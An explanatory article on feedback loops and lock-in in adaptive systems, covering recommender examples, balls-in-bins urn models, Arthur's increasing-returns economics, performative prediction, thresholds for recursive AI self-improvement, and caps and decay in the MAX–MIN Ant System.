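# Limiting self-reinforcement in adaptive AI systems: how to prevent lock-in and keep exploration

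## What is a self-reinforcing loop, and when does it count as lock-in?

An adaptive AI system keeps learning after release, partly from data that its own outputs have influenced. This is a feedback loop. For example, a shop's recommender trains on purchases that its recommendations prompted, and a language model may train on web text that earlier models helped write. Many feedback loops are harmless, but a loop becomes a problem when it reinforces an early success, or an accident that looked like one, until the system stops trying alternatives.

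Suppose a music app has two songs, A and B, that listeners like equally well. The app recommends one song to each visitor and at first chooses by coin toss. On the first day, A happens to get more plays. The app retrains overnight on the day's plays and recommends A more often, so A gets more plays again even though neither song has changed.

The YouTube Music homepage has a loop of this kind, on a much larger scale. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model that trains continuously on the past four weeks of what users saw and played. Users see and play the songs it ranks high, and the next model learns from those plays. New releases have to compete with songs that have already done well, and the model gradually loses the ability to evaluate songs it has not shown.

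### Measuring the loop

The app's policy is the rule it uses to pick the next song, here a pair of probabilities such as 60% for A and 40% for B. Reinforcement is any update that makes the app more likely to repeat a past choice. Exploration means choosing an option that doesn't currently look best in order to learn about it. If A looks better but the app still plays B to 5 of every 100 visitors, those 5 plays are exploration.

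When a change in the output causes a further change in the same direction one round later, the gain is the ratio of the second change to the first. Suppose A's share of recommendations rises by chance from 50% to 60%. If those ten percentage points lead to five more at the next retraining, the gain is 0.5. Later retrainings add 2.5 points, then 1.25, and so on, and the share settles at 70%. With a gain of 1.2, the same ten points lead to 12 more, then 14.4, and A reaches 100% at the third retraining. In real systems the gain changes as the shares change, which is one reason mathematicians study such loops with urn models, where each draw changes the odds of the next.

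Three further quantities describe how lopsided a policy has become. The log-odds gap is the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. With two options, it falls from 1 bit when they are equally likely to 0 when one has all the probability. KL divergence measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one. It is the sum, over all options, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability.

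| Policy (A / B) | Log-odds gap (natural log) | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from 50 / 50 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 90% / 10% | 2.20 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99% / 1% | 4.60 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Entropy barely changes between the last two rows, but the log-odds gap grows by as much as it did between 50% and about 91%. So a system can keep becoming more entrenched long after its behaviour stops visibly changing.

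Many systems and models turn scores into probabilities with a softmax rule, which makes each option's probability proportional to e raised to the power V/τ. V is the option's appeal, and τ, the temperature, controls exploration. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for the choices that simulated shoppers and listeners make on their own. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds gap between two options is the difference in their appeal divided by the temperature. If that difference is 1, a temperature of 1 gives a split of 73 to 27, and a temperature of 0.25 gives 98 to 2.

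### Three outcomes that look alike

Three music apps might each recommend A to 99 of every 100 visitors. Their policies are identical, so we can't distinguish them by entropy or log-odds, but we can by their histories.

The first app played songs A and B to a thousand listeners each. Six hundred liked A and four hundred liked B. The app chooses songs by their recent approval rates, so it settled on A. It converged on the better option and would change its choice if listeners' tastes changed.

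The second app played B to four people early on, and only one liked it. In fact, seven in ten listeners would like B, compared with six in ten for A. This is premature convergence, in which a system settles while a better available option remains undertested. A few hundred more plays of B would probably reveal the mistake, and the app would act on them, but it gathers them slowly because it plays B only one time in a hundred.

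In the third app, A has 10,000 likes and B has 100, and the rule gives 99% of recommendations to whichever has more likes. Tastes then shift so that 80% of listeners like B and only 40% like A. With a thousand visitors a day, A gains about 396 likes and B gains 8, so A's lead keeps growing even though each day's evidence favours B. This is lock-in, because one option dominates and ordinary contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. The app does explore, but its update rule doesn't use what the exploration finds.

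So we should ask whether a settled system tested the alternatives and whether contrary evidence can still change its choice. Premature convergence can also become lock-in if the totals build up before B is properly tested. A system can lock in on the best option too, which does no harm until conditions change. A worse option can win even when users' judgement isn't bad. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) considers users who choose only by quality and position on the page. If the ranker orders items by past selections, the loop can still end with lower-quality items above better ones.

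Comparing people's consumption at a single point in time can hide how it narrows. Barlacchi and colleagues ran simulations built on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. When they compared end states, heavier reliance on recommendations could appear to widen the range of things each person consumed. But when they held reliance fixed and followed the same people over time, that range narrowed under every recommender they tried.

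A large lead may be only temporary. In the 2006 paper *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. Some participants saw no download counts. The rest were divided among eight separate "worlds" and saw only their own world's counts. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another, although the best songs rarely did badly.

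In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) argues that this was mostly not lock-in by early luck. For a crowd to lock in on a worse option, the chance that the next person picks it must at least equal the share who picked it before. Suppose 15% of people would choose the worse option unprompted, but 95% of the first group happened to choose it. If the next group goes halfway between its own taste and the crowd, 55% choose it. If the two groups are equal in size, the overall share falls to 75%, so the crowd influences the next group less, and the lead gradually disappears. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and found that popularity came to track quality more closely in all eight worlds of the first experiment and in seven of eight in the second, where the page listed songs by popularity. The experiments stopped before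 the process had finished, so full correction remains an inference.

The result does not transfer easily to recommenders. Van de Rijt assumes that people can still find the unpopular options, but a recommender that ranks by past success prevents them from doing so.

### Arthur's account, and the version for beliefs

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the classic account of lock-in for competing technologies. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody prefers either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone drives on that side.

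In Brian Arthur's formal model, two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, one preferring technology A and the other B. Each technology is worth more to a new buyer if it already has more users, which economists call increasing returns. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives numbers adapted from the 1989 version: a buyer gets 10 from the favoured technology and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of that technology. While the counts stay close, buyers follow their own taste and A's lead rises and falls at random. Once A leads by more than 20, even the buyers who favour B do better with A, so everyone picks A and the lead can only grow. If both kinds of buyer are equally common, one technology gets that far ahead after roughly 440 buyers on average. If popularity lowered a technology's value instead, buyers would switch to whichever had fallen behind, and the market would split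 about evenly.

Arthur drew four properties from the increasing-returns case. First, the outcome may be inefficient. In a variant that Puffert also reports, A is worth 10 to a buyer plus 0.1 per earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 per earlier adopter. Every buyer chooses A because it is worth more at the time, but after 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters. Second, the outcome is inflexible. In the first model, when A has just pulled 21 ahead, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would win back B's natural buyers, but a hundred buyers later it would take more than 10. Third, the outcome is unpredictable, since an observer who knows every payoff can foresee that one technology will take the market but not which. Fourth, it depends on small early events, here the order in which the first buyers arrived.

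Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, restates the case and adds that rational expectations about later buyers can worsen the tendency toward lock-in. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, reports that the article has more than 13,000 citations and credits it with showing that the old view that markets choose the best technology holds only under some conditions.

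Economists still dispute how often the inefficiency occurs. As Puffert recounts, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people who can foresee a better outcome have a reason to steer towards it. For example, the owner of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. They also challenged the favourite example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur's 1983 paper calls QWERTY manifestly inefficient and mentions a report that the rival Dvorak layout is 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that claims of dramatic superiority rested on dubious experiments, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert answers that foresight is often missing, and that a market can lock in before anyone knows the payoffs. This seems to describe a learning system better, because the system has little information about an option it has barely tried, unless its designer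 accepts worse results at first to test B, much as B's owner would accept early losses.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to ideas rather than products. It defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives become marginal or vanish. It adds that such beliefs are "hard to change with opposing evidence", and its formal model, in which people and an AI system learn from one another, treats the entrenchment as irreversible. This closely resembles Arthur's lock-in, except that Arthur's buyers are right that the popular technology benefits them more. A belief's popularity makes people more confident in it without making it more likely to be true, because they count their own opinions again when the AI system repeats them. The paper uses loss of diversity as its observable sign of lock-in,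 but this is weak evidence on its own, since diversity also falls when a population abandons an error.

### Why reinforcement has to stay, and how to limit it

A designer could stop the loop by setting the gain to zero, so that plays never affect recommendations. But the system learns through reinforcement, so without it the app would stay at 50/50 even if 60% of listeners liked A and 20% liked B. It would please 40 visitors in 100, when it could please 60 by always recommending A. A play depends on both the listener's taste and the app's decision to show the song, but a plain update credits both to the song. Designers therefore try to limit reinforcement without removing it, though every method has drawbacks.

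A cap sets a fixed limit on an option's strength, for instance by giving any song at most 95% of recommendations. Decay shrinks old evidence. If the app multiplies past likes by 0.9 each day, a lead of 10,000 falls to about 420 in a month, unless new likes replace what was lost, as they often do. YouTube Music's four-week window already discards older plays, but the loop persists because familiar songs keep getting new plays. When Ranganathan and colleagues gave extra weight to the most recent days, they found no significant gain for new releases.

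An anchor is a fixed reference that pulls every update back towards it. If the app gives one fifth of the weight to a 50/50 reference, a 99/1 policy becomes roughly 89/11. About 11 in 100 visitors then still hear song B, even if it really is the worse song.

Deliberate exploration provides information about neglected options. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) found in a theoretical analysis that the best remedies were continuous random exploration and a pool of candidates that grows at least linearly. More accurate models often sped up the narrowing. Results from live systems are less clear. Ranganathan and colleagues first multiplied the scores of recent releases. The number of times users saw new releases jumped, then fell back to normal within days, partly because the system retrained on the unclicked songs and partly because separate homepage rules demote whatever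 has been shown too often. Boosting songs about which the model was uncertain worked better, raising engagement with day-old releases by 7.75%, though artist diversity fell by 0.95%. But adding the component that estimates uncertainty, without using its output to rank anything, raised the same engagement by 5.32%. The researchers cannot fully explain this, and it is unclear how much of the 7.75% gain came from exploration.

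Correcting the incoming data addresses the double cause directly. If the app shows A to 90 people and B to 10, and half of each group likes what it hears, the raw count is 45 likes for A and 5 for B. Dividing each count by the probability of being shown gives 50 for each. The correction also adds noise, because each like for B now counts as ten, so one stray like moves B's total from 50 to 60. Ranganathan and colleagues tried variants of this correction, found training unstable, and never ran them on live users.

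Giving smaller rewards for repeated success changes the update itself. If the app scores each song by the square root of its likes, 10,000 likes against 100 become scores of 100 against 10, and a policy proportional to the scores gives song A 91% instead of 99%. Each additional like still raises a song's score, but by less than the one before. The drawback is that song A gets 91% even if it deserves 99%.

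## How strong must feedback be before lock-in is certain?

Every way of limiting reinforcement has drawbacks, so a designer needs to know how much limiting is enough. Mathematicians have found an exact threshold for several simple feedback loops. It is the point at which a small lead starts to grow, rather than shrink, over one round of learning.

### The linear loop

The simplest loop follows the rule x(t+1) = g·x(t) + u, where x(t) is how far the system is from its neutral position in round t, g is the gain, and u is an outside push that recurs every round. In the music app, x could be the number of percentage points by which song A's share exceeds 50%. With u = 10 and g = 0.5, x climbs towards 20, as in the earlier example where A's share settled at 70%.

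In general, a loop that starts at zero reaches, after t rounds,

x(t) = u(1 + g + g² + … + g^(t−1)).

Multiplying the bracket by 1 − g cancels every term except the first and the last and leaves 1 − g^t, so x(t) = u(1 − g^t)/(1 − g). When g lies between 0 and 1, g^t shrinks towards zero and x settles at u/(1 − g), so the loop multiplies the outside push u by 1/(1 − g).

| Gain g | Total amplification 1/(1 − g) | Rounds needed to get 90% of the way |
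|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |

At a gain of exactly 1, x grows by u every round and never settles. Above 1, each increase is larger than the one before. In practice a share can't pass 100%, so the growth ends when one option has everything.

It is hard to tell from early data which side of the threshold a loop is on. With a push of 1 per round, x reaches 18.2 after twenty rounds if the gain is 0.99, 20 if it is 1, and 22.0 if it is 1.01. Only the loop with a gain of 0.99 will level off.

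Lock-in by accident starts with a one-off push, and in this model such a push has permanent effects only if the gain, g, is at least 1. A push of ten points leaves 10g points after one round, 10g² after two, and so on. With a gain of 0.5, less than one point remains after four rounds. With a gain of 0.99, the push still fades, but half of it remains after 69 rounds. With a gain of 1, it stays permanently, and above 1 it grows.

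### Balls in bins

The linear loop leaves out chance and the growing stock of past data in a real recommender. Urn models include both. In one such model, balls fall one at a time into two bins, and a bin with n balls gets the next one with probability proportional to n^p. If the bins are songs and the balls are plays, a song with 60 of the first 100 plays gets the next play with probability 55% when p is 1/2, 60% when p is 1, and 69% when p is 2. The exponent on the pheromone trail has the same role in ant-colony search algorithms.

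The exponent p is a kind of gain because the rule multiplies the log-odds gap by p. Near an even split, a lead of one percentage point in past plays becomes a lead of about p percentage points in the chance of getting the next play.

*Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) describes three regimes, building on a result that Khanin and Khanin first proved in a model of neuron growth. The regimes cover any rule in which the chance that a bin holding n balls gets the next one is proportional to some function f(n) that stays above a positive minimum. Within each regime, the outcome has probability 1, whatever the starting counts.

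| Sum of 1/f(n) | Sum of 1/f(n)² | Exponent, if f(n) = n^p | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | p > 1 | Monopoly: from some moment on, one bin gets every ball |
| infinite | finite | 1/2 < p ≤ 1 | One bin eventually leads for good, but both keep receiving balls |
| infinite | infinite | p ≤ 1/2 | The lead changes hands for ever |

The proof uses a device that Oliveira traces to Rubin, in which each bin has its own alarm clock. While a bin holds n balls, its clock rings after a random, exponentially distributed time with mean 1/f(n), and the bin then gets a ball. The chance that a particular clock rings first is proportional to f(n) for its bin, so the order in which bins get balls has the same probabilities as in the original process. The clocks run independently, so we can ask how long each bin would need to collect infinitely many balls.

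On average, that time is the sum of 1/f(n). For p = 2, starting from one ball, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. Both bins would finish in a finite time, and the chance that they finish at exactly the same moment is zero. When the first one finishes, the other has only a finite number of balls. The original process never gets past that moment, so the other bin never receives any more, and the first has a monopoly. For p = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so neither bin finishes and both keep receiving balls.

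The second sum determines whether one bin stays ahead, because it is proportional to the variance of the difference between the two clocks. If the sum is finite, the difference converges, and one bin reaches every large count before the other. Otherwise the difference keeps fluctuating, and neither bin stays ahead. An early lead grows on average like t^p, where t is the total number of balls, while chance changes the lead by about √t. The early lead therefore grows faster than the effect of chance when p is above 1/2.

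The middle regime contains two cases. At p = 1, the classic Pólya urn, each bin's share settles at a random level, and if each bin starts with one ball, every level is equally likely. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher showed that the shares even out when p is between 1/2 and 1. One bin still eventually takes a permanent lead, which grows in number of balls but shrinks as a percentage.

When p = 2, monopoly can begin with the first new ball. Suppose each bin starts with one ball, so the first new ball is equally likely to land in either. The bin that gets it then leads by 2 balls to 1. It gets the next ball with probability 4/5 and, if it keeps winning, the ones after that with probabilities 9/10, 16/17 and so on. The chance that it gets every later ball is the infinite product of n²/(n² + 1) from n = 2 upwards, which equals 2π/sinh(π), or about 0.54. In more than half of all runs, therefore,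 the other bin never receives a new ball. For p = 1 the factors are 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, and their product falls to zero, so the chance that one bin gets every new ball is zero.

Even when monopoly is certain, it can take a long time. For p = 1.1, the same calculation gives a chance of only about 1 in 12,000 that one bin takes every ball, although monopoly is still certain eventually. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) shows that, for p above 1, the chance that the losing bin collects more than n balls falls like n^(1−p). Making n ten times larger cuts that chance to a tenth when p is 2, but only by about a fifth when p is 1.1. The chance that the two bins are still fairly close after n balls falls at the same rate.

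Once a clear leader exists, it usually stays in front. Oliveira finds that if p is above 1 and one bin has 52% of a large number of balls, its share will almost certainly never drop to 51%. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* (Oliveira and Spencer, 2018) shows that for any p above 1/2, the chance that a bin with a fixed minority share ever takes the lead for good falls exponentially with the number of balls already present. Even a narrow lead can be decisive, because it only has to be on the order of the square root of the number of balls. With 10,000 balls split 5,050 to 4,950, the leader has about an 84% chance of staying ahead permanently at p = 1 and about 96% at p = 2.

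When p is at most 1/2, no leader is permanent, but a lead can still last a very long time. Oliveira shows that if one bin starts with a clear majority of t balls and p is below 1/2, the time until the other bin overtakes it grows like t^(1 + 1/(1−2p)). For p = 1/4 that is t³, so 1,000 starting balls imply a wait on the order of a billion balls. At p = 1/2 the wait grows exponentially with t. The music app that scored songs by the square root of their likes has p = 1/2. If listeners like both songs equally, the leading song will eventually lose its lead, but perhaps not within the life of the app. Its percentage lead shrinks in the meantime, which probably matters more for the songs behind it than a change of leader.

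These results assume that balls arrive one at a time, but most recommenders retrain on a batch. *Time-Dependent Balls and Bins Model with Positive Feedback* (Sidorova, 2018) lets the number of new balls vary from round to round, with each ball choosing its bin independently. For p above 1, and under mild regularity conditions on the batch sizes, one bin's share still approaches 100%. Strict monopoly can fail, but only if the batches grow extremely fast. At p = 1, neither bin's share shrinks to zero, however the batches grow. An app that picks a single song for everyone each day instead puts the whole batch in one bin. If each batch is then as large as all the earlier ones together, one bin is certain to take over, even at p = 1. So an app that picks separately for each visitor is safer than one that picks once for all of them, even when the probabilities are the same.

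In all these models, the two bins are also equally attractive. Suppose instead that song B is twice as attractive, so its clock runs twice as fast at every count. For p below 1, B's share settles at a fixed value regardless of luck (80% at p = 1/2). At p = 1, B's share always approaches 100%. But for p = 2, starting with one ball each, song A still gets every new ball in about 10% of runs. So when p is above 1, a worse option can win permanently.

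### When a model changes the data it learns from

Many systems fit a model to data, act on its predictions, and fit it again, without counting past choices. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that alter what they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Crime forecasts likewise change where police patrol. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model.

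Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. This movement is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The other two quantities describe the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises. Smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a large γ means the loss rises steeply on all sides of a single lowest point.

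If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss at its old lowest point by at most εβ. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. That ratio is an upper bound on the gain. If ε is below γ/β, the ratio is below 1, and each retraining brings any two starting models closer together, so they all converge to the same stable point. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the theorem, the distance to that point after t retrainings is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the original distance. With a ratio of 0.8, at most about 11% of the distance remains after ten retrainings.

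*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example that reduces exactly to the linear loop. The model has a single parameter, θ, and every data point equals 1 + εθ. The loss is −β times the data point times θ, plus γθ²/2. Setting the slope to zero with the data held fixed gives a new θ of (εβ/γ) times the old θ, plus β/γ. The gain is therefore εβ/γ, the push is β/γ, and the stable point is the push divided by one minus the gain. When ε = γ/β, the gain is 1 and there is no stable point. When ε is larger, a stable point exists mathematically, but learning moves θ away from it.

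Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. In their simplest example, every outcome is 0 when the model's prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. Cutoffs like this are common because schools and banks often act only when a score crosses a threshold. When each round of retraining uses a finite sample, the guarantee requires a stricter condition, ε < γ/(2β), and ensures only that the model gets close to the stable point.

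Below the threshold, an early accident can't decide where retraining ends. But a stable model can still be a bad one, and you can't tell this from its own data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which we can read as two groups of borrowers. If the bank predicts a 50% default rate for everyone, 60% of one group and 40% of the other default. Suppose that each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.3 points to the actual rate. Retraining then settles at predictions of about 64% and 36%, which exactly match the actual default rates. The bank sees no error, although its forecasts have widened the gap between the groups from 20 points to 29.

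The stable model also doesn't have the lowest error. In this example, a model that predicts 75% and 25% does. Its predictions are exaggerated, but they push the actual rates to 67.5% and 32.5%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Minimising error after feedback could therefore harm the borrowers more than plain retraining does. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and lowest-error models are close together when ε is small compared with γ. When ε is larger, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges for every ε below γ/β, but converges to the model with the highest error when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β.

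Later work relaxes the threshold. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) measures changes in a model's predictions instead of its parameters, and proves convergence if √3/2 (about 0.87) times the ratio is below 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the threshold by changing what counts as a solution. They use a mixture that picks at random among all the models trained so far, instead of one final model. If the training method has "no regret", meaning that its average loss ends up nearly as low as that of the best single model in hindsight, the mixture is nearly stable however people respond to the predictions.

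The cutoff example shows why this helps. Retraining on all past data, starting from a prediction of 0, gives 1, then 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching one half because the old data damp each swing. Finding a single stable model, without randomness, is much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that this problem is PPAD-complete above the threshold, so researchers generally believe it has no efficient solution. However, the mixture gives some people predictions from an early, poor model. It is also stable only on average, and its stability, like the accuracy of the bank's forecasts, is not a sign of quality.

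### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now help to build their successors, which is a feedback loop in capability. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a threshold for it, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the recursive gain, or how much an increase in AI capability could raise the productivity of later AI research. The factor χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. The hardening rate σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises. If a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, then R is 0.75, and an extra improvement has less effect with each development cycle. If better testing and integration raise χ to 0.9, R becomes 1.35 and the effect compounds.

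The formula for R doesn't include the speed of research, because in Burtsev's equation for a small lead in capability, that speed multiplies both the feedback that enlarges the lead and the hardening that erodes it. Doubling the number of researchers or the amount of computing power can therefore speed up progress without changing R. When R is just above 1, a lead grows so slowly that nobody could distinguish it from ordinary progress. At the starting speed in Burtsev's reference settings, an R of 1.1 would double a lead only about every 87 years. The steepness of a capability curve therefore doesn't show whether AI progress is amplifying itself.

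An improvement also has to reach the next system before it can help again. If that takes time τ, a lead can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, however fast research goes. With R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the lead takes at least ten months to double. If a research approach has a ceiling, σ rises without limit near it, so R eventually falls below 1 again. A new approach could raise the ceiling and start another episode.

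Burtsev simulates several values of a, with χ rising and σ growing as capability increases. The table gives the years until capability passes two illustrative thresholds, one for artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad competence across important tasks) and one for superintelligence. In the scenario without feedback, AGI arrives in 2050, a date chosen to fit expert surveys.

| Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
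|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

No one has measured a, χ or σ directly, so these figures are not forecasts. In the second row, feedback shortens the time to superintelligence by 22 years even though it never comes near the threshold. The threshold marks a qualitative change, but feedback has large effects below it as well as above it.

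Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose each of three laboratories has an internal R of 0.6 and gains another 0.25 from the advances of each of the other two. The network's R is then 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, which is above the threshold. So checking each loop separately isn't enough when the loops share data or ideas.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach a similar threshold by a different method. They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. They then multiply the elasticities along each loop and add up the loops. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. By their rough estimate, the loop would pass this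 threshold if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain at about 9% for the period since coding agents launched, and it has been rising.

That puts the loop below the threshold for now, but with little confidence. In a note from the AI evaluator METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result also depends on how much of the work AI takes over. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. The model also includes a second loop, in which higher economic output funds more research.

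### What the thresholds share

Each threshold is the point where the feedback reinforcing a lead equals the force wearing it down. In the urn, the opposing force is the dilution of each new ball by the old ones. In retraining, it is the curvature of the loss, which holds the model in place, and in AI research it is the growing difficulty of progress. Qiu and colleagues' model of shared beliefs also has a threshold, which applies to how much people and an AI system trust one another.

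These models differ more in their assumptions than in their arithmetic. The linear loop has a constant gain. In the urn model, no ball is ever removed, the rule stays fixed, and even the weakest bin keeps some chance of being picked. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of which models people saw before, though Farina and Perdomo extend the result to cases where the whole history matters. Burtsev reduces capability to one number and tests only small departures from a slowly changing path. A live recommender probably violates several of these assumptions, so the thresholds are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what will happen.

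The measured strength of feedback also depends on where the designer measures it. In the urn with p = 2, near an even split, a one-point change in a song's share of past plays changes its chance of the next play by about two points, a gain of about 2. If the leading song's share slips from 99% to 98%, its chance of the next play falls only from 99.99% to 99.96%, a gain of about 0.03. This low gain keeps the leader in place, but an engineer who nudged the system there and watched the disturbance die away might conclude that the feedback was weak. The engineer would find the dangerous value only by testing near an even split.

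## How do caps and decay limit reinforcement?

In the urn models, balls are never removed, so the leader's total can grow without limit. Decay and caps both prevent that. In *MAX–MIN Ant System*, Stützle and Hoos (2000) combined the two in a search algorithm that reinforces its best results very strongly. They varied one part at a time to see what each contributed.

### How artificial ants search

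The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits each of n cities once. With 100 cities there are more than 10^155 possible tours, so no program can check them all. Ant algorithms look for good tours by imitating how real ants find short paths. Dorigo and Stützle's *Ant Colony Optimization* describes an experiment in which ants could reach food by a short or a long branch of a bridge. Ants that took the short branch came back first, so their scent built up faster there, and in most trials all the ants ended up using it.

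In the software, an "ant" is a random procedure that builds a tour one city at a time. Each link between two cities i and j has a trail strength τ(i,j), the counterpart of the scent. An ant in city i goes next to an unvisited city j with a probability proportional to

τ(i,j)^α × (1/d(i,j))^β,

where d is the distance. Stützle and Hoos mostly use α = 1 and β = 2. Suppose two cities remain, one 10 km away with a trail of 2 and the other 5 km away with a trail of 1. Their weights are 2/100 and 1/25, so the ant picks the nearer city with probability two thirds.

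When all the ants have finished, the algorithm updates every trail:

new τ = ρ × old τ + Δ.

The persistence ρ is the fraction of a trail that remains after each round, so at ρ = 0.98, 2% evaporates per round. The deposit Δ is 1/L for links in a rewarded tour of length L and zero for all other links, so shorter tours receive larger deposits.

In the original Ant System, every ant deposits pheromone. On a standard 100-city problem, its tours averaged 5.6% longer than the shortest possible tour. MAX–MIN Ant System lets only one ant deposit pheromone per round, either the best of that round or the best so far. After constructing the same number of tours, it came within 0.18% of the shortest possible length.

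Such strong reinforcement works because good tours share many links. Stützle and Hoos examined thousands of tours that a standard local search could no longer improve. In a 783-city problem, these differed from the closest optimal tour in 26% of their links on average, and the shorter ones tended to differ less (the correlation was 0.62). In randomly generated problems of assigning facilities to locations, the correlation was close to zero, so knowing a good solution gives little help in finding the best one. On these problems, the version of the algorithm with a simple local search performed much worse than its rivals.

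The search can stagnate. Once one link at every city has much more pheromone than the others, all the ants build the same tour, and the next deposit reinforces it.

### Decay without a lower limit

A link that receives a deposit in every round follows the linear loop, with ρ as the gain and the deposit as the outside push, so its trail settles at the deposit divided by 1 − ρ. The largest possible deposit is 1/L*, where L* is the length of the shortest tour, so no trail can stay above the upper limit τmax = 1/((1 − ρ)L*). At ρ = 0.98, this limit is 50 times the largest deposit. Nobody knows L* in advance, so the algorithm uses the length of the best tour so far and raises the limit whenever it finds a shorter one.

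After the first round, the upper limit never lowers a trail's value. A trail at τmax loses (1 − ρ)τmax to evaporation and gains at most the same amount from a deposit, so evaporation already keeps it from exceeding the limit. In practice, the limit sets the starting value of every trail and the scale for the lower limit.

Evaporation also limits how much contrary evidence it takes to change the leader. If a link at τmax drops out of the best tour and a rival with almost no trail replaces it, then at ρ = 0.98 the rival is ahead after 35 rounds, no matter how long the old link had led. Without evaporation, a lead built up over 1,000 rounds would take about 1,000 rounds to match.

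But the system still has to receive the contrary evidence, and evaporation alone makes that less likely. Evaporation shrinks all trails by the same percentage, so their ratios don't change, and an option that no ant tries only loses strength. In the Pólya urn, which has no decay, song A's share settles at a random level. Suppose we add decay, so that each play multiplies song A's share by 0.98 and then adds two percentage points if the app played A. On average the share still doesn't change. But its steps no longer get smaller as plays accumulate, so it can't settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and it keeps moving until one song has nearly the whole share. Dorigo and Stützle call evaporation "a useful form of forgetting", which is fair as long as something keeps the losing option available.

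### Deriving the lower limit

In MAX–MIN Ant System that protection comes from the lower limit, τmin. Stützle and Hoos call the algorithm converged when one link at every city has the trail τmax and all the others have τmin. They then choose p_best, the probability that an ant in this state rebuilds the best tour exactly. A tour takes n choices. If an ant makes the favoured choice with the same probability p_dec each time, then p_dec^n = p_best, so

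p_dec = p_best^(1/n).

An ant has many cities to choose from at the start of a tour and few at the end, on average about n/2. If we ignore distances, the favoured link competes with n/2 − 1 others at the lower limit:

p_dec = τmax / (τmax + (n/2 − 1)τmin).

Solving for the lower limit gives

τmin = τmax(1 − p_dec) / ((n/2 − 1)p_dec).

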